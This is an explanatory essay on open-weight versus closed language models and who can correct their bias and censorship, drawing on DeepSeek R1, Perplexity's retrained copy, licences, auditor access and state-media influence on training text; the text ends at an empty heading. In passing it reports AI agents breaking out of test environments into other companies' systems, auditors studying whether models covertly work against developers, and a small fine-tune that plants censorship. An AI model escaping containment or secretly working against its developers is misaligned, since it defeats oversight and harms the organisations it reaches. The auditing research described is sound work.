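# Open and closed AI models: who can correct bias and censorship

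## Open and closed models, and what it means to correct one

Developers release large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in two main ways. An open-weight model can be downloaded, run and altered by anyone with enough hardware. A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and people can use it only through an app or a paid connection. This difference affects who can correct bias or censorship in a model's answers.

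The Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight model called R1 in January 2025. People quickly found that it avoided questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989, in which Chinese troops killed hundreds of pro-democracy protesters. The AI search company Perplexity trained a copy of R1 further to remove the censorship. On 18 February 2025, according to Artificial Analysis's page *R1 1776*, Perplexity released the result for anyone to download. Outsiders could not have done the same to OpenAI's or Anthropic's closed models, because they have no copy to work on.

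### Stanley's claim

Jay Stanley, a policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), turned this contrast into a general claim in September 2025. In *Open vs. Closed*, Stanley (2025) argued that when a model is open enough, people can combat behaviour that its creators tried to instil, and gave Perplexity's version of R1 as his example. When the model is closed, he wrote, "nobody has even a chance of fixing" its censorship, bias or other "perceived flaws". This is false if read literally, since the company that owns a closed model can retrain it. Stanley must mean that nobody outside the company can fix the model, which is the claim worth testing.

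The idea that people could correct open models was already in circulation. In a February 2025 comment republished by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), Harvard fellow Ben Brooks wrote that anyone could download R1, probe it for undesirable behaviour and "unwind censorship". Stanley was more careful about open models, though he did not hedge his claim about closed ones. He wrote that language models are unpredictable, so it is unclear how easy or thorough such "de-programming" is. He also thought that success might depend on when the developer introduced the censorship. A developer can let a model learn about a subject and later train it not to discuss it, or can remove the subject from the original training text. Stanley warned that the second kind of censorship "may be harder to root out".

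All this is part of a longer argument about power. Stanley's series of essays began, in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025), with George Orwell's remark that tanks suit despots because they are complex and expensive, while rifles are "inherently democratic". Stanley asks which of these a language model resembles. He thinks the answer depends on how accessible the training of new models is, whether people can run models on their own machines, and whether open models keep up with closed ones. In his view, open research spreads expertise, and more expertise leads to more models, each with less power. Openness also gives researchers a better chance of finding racial bias, slanted viewpoints or censorship, and someone has to find a flaw before anyone can fix it or build a rival without it. His concern includes American companies, and he cites reports that tech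 billionaires such as Elon Musk appear to have suppressed disfavoured information in language models. He thinks openness matters more when fewer models dominate, and suggests that the ability to correct a dominant one may be crucial.

### How a model comes to answer as it does

A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, a training algorithm processes vast amounts of text and adjusts the weights until the model can predict text and then generate it. R1 has 671 billion weights, and Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion. Anyone who has a model's weights can change them, though nobody can find a political opinion by reading through them.

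Developers set a model's weights in stages. The first, pre-training, uses the most computing power. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this stage as the model learning patterns from a huge body of text. Most of what the model can recall about the world comes from pre-training. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves towards users, for instance by rewarding desirable answers and penalising undesirable ones. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The developer can do it, and so can an outsider with the weights and enough computing power, as Perplexity did when it altered R1.

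A company that runs a model as a service supplements the weights with components such as system prompts and service filters. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message, such as a rule about tone or subjects to avoid. A service filter is a separate check that blocks or replaces a question or an answer. Programmers usually reach the service through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the model and receive its output, but not its weights.

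R1 shows why it matters which of these layers does the censoring. Meyer (2025), in *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, reported that DeepSeek's own app would start to show an answer about Tiananmen Square that mentioned the massacre, then replace it with an apology. A filter in the service was removing text that the model had already produced. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, asked five Chinese chatbot services 80 sensitive questions in March 2025, each in English and in two forms of written Chinese. They found filters acting on the user's question, on the model's answer and on the web search that feeds it. They argue that companies use these filters because post-training is too unreliable a way to obey strict censorship laws.

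Downloading R1 avoids DeepSeek's filter but does not remove all the censorship. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) examined R1 itself and found censorship in the downloadable weights. It was the first case they knew of in which such behaviour persisted when a model ran on a user's own machine. Meyer found less censorship in a small model on a laptop, which answered questions about Tiananmen and the suppression of the Uyghurs, but not whether Xi Jinping had done any bad things. That model was not R1, however, but a much smaller one from another company, to which DeepSeek had transferred R1's knowledge.

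The Bau Lab's *Auditing AI Bias* reports that R1, when prompted in an unusual way, described the events at Tiananmen Square in detail that its normal answers leave out. The pre-training text therefore included the subject, and the omissions probably came from post-training. By Stanley's reasoning, this makes R1 one of the easier models to correct, so success with R1 is weak evidence about models whose developers filtered the training text first.

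Controllability is the ability to decide how a model answers. Anyone who can change the weights, the system prompt or the service filters has it. With a closed model, one company controls all three. A developer that publishes the weights gives everyone else the same ability, but only over the copies they run themselves.

### What a developer can release or withhold

The words "open" and "closed" suggest a switch with two positions. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) call that a dangerous oversimplification, which the AI debate inherited from open source software, and Stanley too treats openness as a scale. A developer can release or withhold each part of a model separately. The parts that Stanley considers most significant are:

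- the data for pre-training and post-training;
- the computer code that carries out the training;
- the weights, both as they stood after pre-training and in their final form;
- documentation of the training methods, which can be useful or nearly worthless;
- a licence that lets anyone copy, modify and use the model.

Meta released little more than the weights of its first Llama model in 2023. DeepSeek released R1's weights under a permissive licence, with extensive documentation, but did not release the training data.

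*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides a model more finely, into 17 components. It also separates two meanings of "open". Completeness is how many of the components a developer has released, and openness is whether the licences leave people free to use them. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, BigScience, a research collaboration, published the weights, data and code of its model BLOOM, but the framework does not count BLOOM as open because its licence restricts what people may do with it.

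Companies often describe any downloadable model as "open source", a habit that critics call openwashing. The Open Source Initiative, which sets the standard for the term in software, has a much stricter definition for AI. People must be free to use the system, study it, modify it (including to change its output) and share it. To make that possible, the developer has to release not only the weights but also the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, when volunteers tested existing models against the definition, Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit groups, passed. Meta's Llama 2, Mistral's Mixtral and the Grok model from Elon Musk's company failed.

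Even this definition lets a developer withhold data that it cannot legally share, such as medical records, if it describes the data in detail. Stanley suggests a stricter test, under which a model is "fully open" if any researcher could use the same data and method to produce more or less the same model. Such a model comes with its weights, training data, code and method.

The Open Source Initiative treats "How do you fix a buggy AI system?" as a core question behind its definition of open source AI. It answers that this takes the code that prepared the data, the training code, the weights, and all the data that the developer can legally share. But it concedes that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from the training data. Perplexity, for example, corrected DeepSeek's model without DeepSeek's training data.

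Outsiders need a model's training data to diagnose its problems. James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), dismisses the release of weights alone as "open distribution". With only the weights, researchers cannot study how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions or audit how fairly it represents different populations. They can only guess from the finished model's behavior. This is a serious handicap in the case that worried Stanley, where a developer removed material before pre-training, because nobody else can inspect the data that would show the removal.

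### Four things that "correcting" can mean

Stanley's word "fixing" could cover several quite different achievements, and his claim is easier to test once they are apart.

1. *Finding a flaw.* Someone shows, by questioning the model or by studying its weights, that it gives biased or censored answers. The answers stay as they were.
2. *Avoiding the flaw in one's own use.* A user or a company gets better answers for itself, perhaps with a different system prompt or a privately altered copy. Everybody else gets the old answers.
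3. *Releasing a corrected copy.* An outsider alters the weights and publishes the result, as Perplexity did. The benefit goes to people who choose the copy over the original model.
4. *Getting the original changed for everyone.* The developer alters its own model, possibly because outsiders have embarrassed it or because a regulator insists. Users of the service get the new answers without doing anything.

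Stanley is right about corrected copies almost by definition, since nobody can publish an altered version of weights they do not have. But anyone with an account can look for flaws in a closed model by asking it questions and recording its answers. Stanley treats detection as a step before fixing and claims only that openness makes it easier. It is harder to say whether people can avoid a flaw in their own use of a closed model, because "closed" covers several degrees of access. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through an API, and Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example.

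Outsiders can correct their own copies of an open-weight model, but they cannot change the original. In March 2025, about a month after Perplexity published its corrected copy of R1, Ablove and colleagues found that DeepSeek's own service still blocked sensitive questions. Closed models may have an advantage in delivering corrections. Bengio and colleagues point out that a company that hosts its model can roll out a fix to all users at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model cannot make people adopt an update. The developer also cannot recall copies already in circulation, so if DeepSeek removed the censorship from R1, the old weights would still be on other people's machines.

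### Who decides that something is a flaw

Bias is a systematic lean in a model's answers or decisions, and the term only makes sense relative to a stated standard. Censorship is withholding or distorting information on certain topics because of a rule or pressure. A censored model can refuse to answer, or it can give a slanted answer that repeats an approved account or omits key facts.

Naseh and colleagues recorded both refusals and slanted answers from R1. When asked to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, it replied that it could not answer. When asked about the background to Taiwan's independence movement, it asserted that Taiwan has belonged to China since ancient times and that reunification will surely come. Of roughly 10,030 English prompts that set off R1's censorship, 97.3% drew a stock pro-China answer and only 2.7% an outright refusal, so a test that counted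 only refusals would have missed nearly all the censorship on these prompts. The researchers kept only prompts that R1 censored, so these figures don't measure how often it censors.

Not every refusal is a flaw. Nearly all developers train their models to refuse requests for help with building explosives, and few people object. Naseh and colleagues call such shared limits "global censorship" and use "local censorship" for limits that reflect one developer's own policies or politics. They tell the two apart by comparing models. They found that an earlier collection of 1,156 prompts on sensitive Chinese topics was a poor test of Chinese censorship, because o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model, also refused about 83% of them. Many of the prompts asked for something harmful that happened to involve China. Comparing models cannot, however, detect a bias that all the major models share.

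Correcting a model also requires choosing whose standard to apply. Chinese rules oblige companies that offer generative AI to the public to "uphold the core socialist values", so what a user in London sees as a defect is legal compliance for DeepSeek. Stanley's phrase "perceived flaws" allows for such disagreement more than Perplexity's model card for *R1 1776*, which promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" based on a test of more than 1,000 examples that Perplexity chose and graded itself. Most readers outside China will prefer Perplexity's account of Tiananmen to DeepSeek's, with good reason. But the same access that let Perplexity remove a political slant from R1 would let someone else add a different one.

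## What each kind of access lets outsiders do

Perplexity could retrain R1 because DeepSeek had published the weights. Most people who want to examine or correct a model have less access than that, and a few have more. This table compares six levels of access.

| Level of access | What outsiders can observe | What they can measure | What they can change | What they can pass on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
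| Chat with a closed model | Answers from the whole service, filters included | How often it refuses or slants its answers to chosen questions | Only their own questions and settings | Transcripts and findings |
| API with their own system prompt | Answers without the chat app's instructions | The same over thousands of questions, and the effect of different system prompts | The system prompt in their own product | The prompt, the product and the findings |
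| Fine-tuning run by the provider | Answers before and after training, but little of the training itself | How a set of examples shifts the answers | Some behaviour of a private version | The examples and a product, but no weights |
| Negotiated auditor access | Whatever the contract covers, such as unreleased models or training data | Flaws in training, in internal tests and in unreleased versions | Nothing | A report, after the company's redactions |
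| Downloadable weights | Every weight and internal signal, but usually not the training data | Which internal signals accompany a refusal | Anything in their own copy | A corrected copy, if the licence allows it |
| Full release with data and code | All of that, plus the training text and often unfinished versions of the model | Which training text shaped a behaviour | The data or the method, followed by retraining | A new model that others can reproduce |

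The levels of access don't follow a simple order from least to most. An auditor inside OpenAI may read a kind of training data that nobody who downloads R1 has seen, but cannot change any of the model's weights.

### Using a model through its developer's service

Someone who types questions into a chatbot is testing the weights, the system prompt and the filters together. This shows what the public gets, but makes it hard to tell which layer produced a bad answer. An API leaves out the chat app's own instructions. Users can write a different system prompt and run a program that sends the same question a thousand times. But the provider may still run filters behind the API, and users have no sure way to tell.

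Some providers also fine-tune a closed model on a customer's examples. The customer uploads, say, a few hundred questions with better answers, the provider trains a private version on its own machines, and the customer pays to use it. This can change some of the model's behaviour, but the customer never receives the weights.

### How researchers use open-weight and closed models

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) examined what researchers have done with each kind of model. They chose eight families of open-weight models, from OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) to Meta's Llama 3 (2024), and reviewed about 550 papers that named one of them in the title or abstract, starting with the most cited. In 258 of these, researchers had used a model in a way that needed its weights. For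 comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned closed models and found that researchers had used GPT-3, GPT-4 or Claude 3 in 137 of them.

They sorted what the researchers did into eight use cases:

- Five need the weights. These are continuing a model's pre-training on a large body of new text, compressing a model, combining models, measuring how models run on particular hardware, and a mixed group of other modifications.
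- Two mostly need the weights: fine-tuning a model and examining its internal workings. Some closed services offer limited versions of both.
- One, prompting, does not need them. It covers any test that consists of giving a model some input and recording the output.

Of the 258 papers, 67% involved fine-tuning and 27% involved examining a model's internals. Only about 8% involved continued pre-training, perhaps because it takes more data and computing power than many researchers have. Researchers did almost nothing with closed models except prompt them. None of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 papers involved fine-tuning those models, so Miller and colleagues searched separately for papers that did fine-tune closed models. They found eight, all using models from the GPT-3 generation.

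The two "mostly" cases matter most for Stanley's claim, because Perplexity corrected R1 by fine-tuning it, and examining a model's internals can show where a refusal comes from. Closed services allow a little of each, but users of their fine-tuning APIs can learn almost nothing about how the training works. The CSET team thinks this limits the scientific value of most work that relies on those APIs. Continued pre-training matters for Stanley's harder case, in which a developer removed a subject before the model could learn it and somebody would have to teach it. Researchers have used this method to improve GPT-2's Spanish and Llama 2's Chinese, but it requires more text than the fine-tuning APIs can handle.

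The study doesn't show how much research needs model weights, because it excluded papers that merely prompted an open-weight model. Its percentages describe only research that did more than that. It also covers papers only through 2024, and the boundary between its categories depends on what access companies choose to offer. A developer could give API users far more control without releasing the weights. Miller and colleagues think companies have little reason to do so, because wider access could expose their intellectual property and help competitors.

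Access through a service is also temporary. When a developer retires a version, nobody can repeat earlier experiments on it. Governments can cut off access too. In 2026, Stanford HAI recounts, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to take its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models fully offline. An outside audit of either model would have had to stop, whereas researchers who have downloaded R1 can repeat their tests for as long as they keep the file.

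### Auditors inside the companies

Nobody needs a developer's permission to test a model they have downloaded. METR, a non-profit that assesses dangerous abilities and behaviour in advanced AI, has tested both open and closed models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* labels the assessments of models from DeepSeek and Qwen "No company involvement" and those of models from OpenAI and Anthropic "Partnership".

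Outside partners used to see a model shortly before its release. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI gave outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is not enough, since some failures arise earlier in development or depend on the company's procedures. The same reasoning applies to bias, because an auditor who could compare a model before and after post-training could see at which stage a slant appeared.

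In the autumn of 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and into other companies' systems, two developers began to let auditors in, starting with Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. The company argued that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to criminals, but that independent experts can inspect it and report their conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices, on company equipment, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) explains that the company can require redactions in categories agreed beforehand, and that it decides what falls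 into them.

Anthropic used its power to redact in METR's first assessment under high access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The assessment examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose this and did, so readers know how much is missing, but they have to trust METR for much of the argument.

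OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. According to OpenAI's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on the assessment. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could covertly work against their developers. Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models during training.

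*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the non-profit research lab Transluce, sets out the terms of a six-week visit, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant any further access they request. It can request redactions of non-public information, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. An OpenAI oversight committee will receive the complete report. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

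Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who objected that no assessor can read the company's internal chat and that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees. Even Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

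OpenAI can affect the timing of reports as well as their content. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense for a security hole that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a political slant, because users would want to know about it while it still affects the answers they get.

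None of the assessors can correct a model. Goodfire comes closest, because OpenAI's researchers plan to use its findings to make safety improvements, but those researchers will decide whether to make them. The published plans concern deception, monitoring and loss of control, and do not mention political or demographic bias. Other researchers will struggle to check the results. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, said in October that reproducing a test may require a model's weights, according to EconoTimes.

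### What licences and terms of use permit

Downloading a model gives someone the means to alter it, but the right to do so depends on the licence. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, an open source licence that lets anyone use, change, publish or sell copies as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. Perplexity could therefore publish its corrected copy without asking DeepSeek for permission. DeepSeek also stated that people may use R1's output to train other models.

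Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, from July 2024, is more restrictive. It lets people fine-tune the model and publish the result, but they must display "Built with Llama", put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name, and follow Meta's list of banned uses. A company that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model needs separate permission, which Meta may refuse. These terms don't prevent a researcher from correcting a bias, but they could prevent the companies with the largest audiences from distributing the correction. Willison's *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* quotes Nathan Lambert, who worked on the fully open OLMo models, calling the licences for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma "very restrictive" compared with Chinese ones. Lambert made this comparison in 2025, when Alibaba's Qwen 3 was new.

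Closed services restrict their users by contract. The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic had in force in 2025 barred users from reverse engineering the models, except where the law overrides such a ban, and from using the models' output to develop competing ones. The second rule may forbid a cheap way to correct an open-weight model, which is to train it on better answers written by a stronger closed model.

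Under both companies' terms, users could ask about Tiananmen Square or abortion and publish the replies. But both companies restricted attempts to get around a model's safeguards, which a researcher might need to do to find out what answers those safeguards block. A company can close the account of a researcher who breaks its terms, or in principle sue.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a March 2024 paper by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, asked companies to make two commitments to people who test models in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly. The first was a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue them. The second was a technical safe harbour, which would protect them from losing their accounts, with an independent body helping to decide who qualifies. More than 350 people signed a supporting letter. That October, the US Copyright Office declined a related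 request to exempt AI trustworthiness research from the federal ban on breaking digital locks. It found that the obstacles researchers had described came mostly from elsewhere, such as the platforms' control over accounts. This finding gives the proposal some support, because only the companies or a new law could remove those obstacles.

Companies have been more welcoming to security research. OpenAI invites hackers "acting in good faith" to report vulnerabilities and pays for useful reports. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, however, separates security vulnerabilities, which malicious people could exploit and which have a specific technical fix, from "behavioral flaws", which include most problems with how a model responds. A slanted account of Taiwan belongs in the second group, and people may disagree about whether it is a flaw at all. A promise that protects only security researchers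 may therefore not cover someone who documents it.

Permission to use a model and the ability to run it don't always go together. Someone who ignores Meta's licence risks a lawsuit, but the weights will still work. Someone who downloads R1 has all the permission they need, but very likely doesn't have a computer that can run it.

### The hardware needed to run and alter a model

A model's size gives a rough idea of the hardware it needs. To run a model quickly, a computer has to hold all the model's weights in the memory of its graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation. Each weight normally takes up two bytes but can be compressed to half a byte (four bits), usually with some loss of quality.

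Retraining every weight takes much more memory. A standard method uses about 16 bytes per weight: two for the weight itself, two for its next adjustment, and about twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and a record of earlier adjustments. The estimates below multiply these figures by the number of weights.

| Model | Weights | Memory to run | Memory to run, compressed | Memory to retrain every weight |
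|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Olmicro model | 2.7 billion | 5.4 GB | 1.4 GB | 43 GB |
| A 70-billion-weight model | 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB | 1,120 GB |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 GB | 336 GB | 10,700 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | 44,800 GB |

These are minimums, because a model also needs memory for the text it is processing. According to oaoage's *Ai2 の Olmicro* (2026), Olmicro, a set of small models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), needs another 1.55 GiB for a text of 64,000 tokens (word fragments). A more conventional design of the same size would need 7.5 GiB.

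A good laptop can therefore run Olmicro, and one data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory can retrain it. Most of the models in the CSET study had 7 to 70 billion weights, and Miller and colleagues say models of that size would run on one GPU or a small cluster. Even compressed, Kimi K3 would fill 18 of the 80 GB GPUs, and retraining all its weights would take at least 560. Nvidia's newer B300 has 288 GB, so one server with eight of them could run the compressed model.

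Assuming an 80 GB chip rents for $3 an hour, the three eight-chip servers needed to run K3 would cost $72 an hour, and the 560 chips needed to retrain it would cost about $40,000 a day. Outsiders can avoid most of the retraining cost by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them, which takes little more memory than running the model. A hobbyist can correct a small model this way on a gaming computer. Correcting K3 still means renting one or more servers and paying for skilled people and the preparation of training examples.

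Stanley's claim still holds given these figures, but "people" has to be read narrowly. The outsiders who can correct the largest open-weight models are mainly companies, governments and well-funded universities. Everyone else depends on one of them to do the work and publish the result.

### What a full release adds

Developers of closed models say little about their training data. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a score of zero for disclosing how it acquired its training data. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI had named only broad sources, such as public internet data and material from partners, users and human trainers.

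Ai2's *Olmo 3*, from November 2025, announced the release of the "entire model flow", so that outsiders can trace the model's behaviour back to its training data. Ai2's OlmoTrace tool helps them do this by searching the training text for long passages that match an answer word for word. If a model repeated an official account of some event, a researcher could look for documents that contain the same wording. A match doesn't prove that those documents caused the answer, since the model might have learned the same thing from thousands of others. Finding no match doesn't prove much either, because models paraphrase.

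Beyond matching words, researchers have traced models' behaviour to the training data behind it. In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire, which is also working inside OpenAI, used Ai2's open post-training data to study preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes that kept the model's broader gains in ability. A month earlier, Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* reported that the team had traced social reasoning to the text that shaped it, and that writing rich in dialogue and personal relationships had an outsized influence. Ai2 has an interest in publicising such successes, and neither project was about censorship. But both address a problem for people correcting R1, who have to treat a behaviour without knowing what in its training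 caused it.

A full release also lets outsiders experiment with training. In November 2026 Ai2 published Olmicro, five models with between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights. *Introducing Olmicro* (Wiggers, 2026) presents them as a way to study and adapt language models with modest computing resources. The release includes the training data and a reported 1,707 snapshots of the models at intermediate points in their training. With these, a researcher could directly test Stanley's worry about censorship in the training text, which is impossible with weights alone. The researcher could remove every document on a subject, train a small model again from the start, and measure how much fine-tuning can then restore.

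Kimi K3 has about a thousand times as many weights as the largest Olmicro model, so results from Olmicro may not apply to it. Olmicro also performs worse than some comparable models whose training emphasized mathematics and code more. Most people therefore use models that outsiders can't examine as thoroughly.

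## Where bias and censorship enter a model

When someone asks a chatbot what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, four layers can affect the answer: pre-training, post-training, the system prompt and the service filter. Anyone who wants to correct the answer first has to work out which layer is responsible, because a new system prompt won't supply a missing fact.

| Layer | What it could do to the answer | Who can change it in an open-weight model | Who can change it in a closed model |
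|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Leave out the massacre, or bury it under official accounts | The developer chose the text; outsiders can add more but cannot take any out | The developer |
| Post-training | Make the model refuse, or repeat an approved account | Anyone with the weights and enough hardware, in their own copy | The developer, and to a limited extent customers with access to fine-tuning |
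| System prompt | Tell the model to avoid the subject | Whoever runs the copy | The developer, and API customers in their own products |
| Service filter | Block the question or delete the answer | Whoever runs the copy | The developer |

### State media in the pre-training text

Developers take much of their pre-training text from the web, so anyone who publishes enough there can influence a model without its developer's help. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) combines six studies, most of them about China, on whether governments already influence models this way, intentionally or not.

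The team started with CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models, because companies such as OpenAI don't publish their training data. They compared its nearly 190 million Chinese-language documents with two sets of state media: about 531,000 newspaper articles that followed a script from the central government, and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. About 3.1 million CulturaX documents, or 1.64%, shared long stretches of wording with these articles, roughly 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer could not remove most of this text by blocking official websites.

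To test whether closed models had learned from Chinese state media, the researchers gave them the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of it. Five models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word. They completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web no more often, so they had probably seen state media in training.

That doesn't prove that state media changes a model's answers. The ideal test would have been to train a large model twice, with and without state media, but that would have cost far too much. The team approximated it with Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta trained on very little Chinese. They continued pre-training one version on government-scripted news, another on unscripted state-controlled news on similar topics, and a third on ordinary Chinese web text. Each version was trained on up to 64,000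 Chinese documents, and the team saved a copy after every 6,400 and fine-tuned it in English to answer questions. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to compare the copies' answers to 144 prompts about China with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the fine-tuning.

After being trained on just 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese, where 50% would mean no change. All three kinds of text shifted its answers in this direction, but scripted news had the largest effect. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 documents of ordinary web text answered yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and called China a democracy.

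This experiment probably exaggerates the effect on commercial models, because the state media came last in Llama 2's training and later text tends to influence a model more. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but they present it only as showing a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic could run the same experiment on GPT-4o or Claude. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) explains that the researchers instead asked closed models the same political questions in Chinese and English. If Chinese state media had influenced a model, its Chinese answers should be more favourable to Beijing. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 without knowing the original language of either. They picked the Chinese answer as more favourable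 to China 75.3% of the time. For questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. An AI judge picked the Chinese answer in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the team replicated the result on the newest ones available at publication. They also found a similar pattern in 37 other countries, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its main language. The less free a country's press, the more the models favoured its government when asked in the local language instead of English.

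However, a comparison of languages can't isolate the effect of the pre-training text. Developers may post-train a model differently in Chinese, and Chinese writers with no connection to the state may simply be more positive about their country. Waight and colleagues concede that none of the six studies is decisive alone. The only study that shows cause and effect used an open-weight model, so openness has helped researchers understand what may be wrong with closed models too.

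### How post-training adds a slant

Web text probably isn't the whole explanation. The same team found that DeepSeek's R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99% of their prompts, in both English and Chinese. DeepSeek may have used different pre-training text, but its post-training seems the more likely cause.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) argues that geopolitical bias in general originates in post-training. It compares models from four Chinese companies before and after that stage. Post-training made three of them more favourable to China, while Yi, from 01.AI, became slightly less favourable.

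*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about Alibaba's Qwen2.5 by a different method. The researchers trained the version from before post-training to reproduce the finished model's internal signals on harmless prompts. The two versions' signals were then similar on other subjects too, but still differed sharply on politically sensitive Chinese topics. Llama 2 showed no such gap. This suggests that post-training made Qwen2.5 sensitive to these topics, though it can't show that Alibaba intended this.

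These findings are compatible with those of Waight and colleagues, who compared a finished model's answers in two languages. State media on the web could make every model's Chinese answers somewhat more favorable to Beijing, while post-training determines how far a particular model differs from the others.

A little post-training can add censorship to a model. Naseh and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on 1,000 reasoning examples mixed with some of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With 30 such answers, the model censored its responses to 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. Its maths and science scores hardly fell, so those scores alone would not have revealed the change. The censorship also spread to other Chinese topics. Training on ten flat refusals produced a censorship rate of 98.5%, compared with 82% for ten slanted answers.

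Developers often train one model on another's output, so a slant could pass between companies without anyone intending it. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) points out that Nvidia's documentation for one model lists post-training data generated with Chinese models. Nvidia tested that model for unwanted bias only in English.

But censorship doesn't always pass from one model to the next. DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples to give them R1's reasoning ability, a process called distillation. Naseh and colleagues gave these distilled models the 10,030 English prompts that R1 had censored, and none censored more than 0.3% of them. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) overstates this result when it cites the study as evidence that R1's censorship "transfers even to models distilled from it".

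R1 itself was far more consistent. When Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. When they translated their 10,030 prompts, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi, perhaps because DeepSeek put less effort into Korean and Farsi.

DeepSeek's V3, an earlier model that contributed to R1's training, censored only 13.4% of the English prompts. The researchers chose these prompts because R1 censored them, so almost any other model would censor fewer of them. But the gap is large enough to suggest that much of R1's censorship came from training that V3 did not share.

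### Recognising a sensitive topic and deciding what to say

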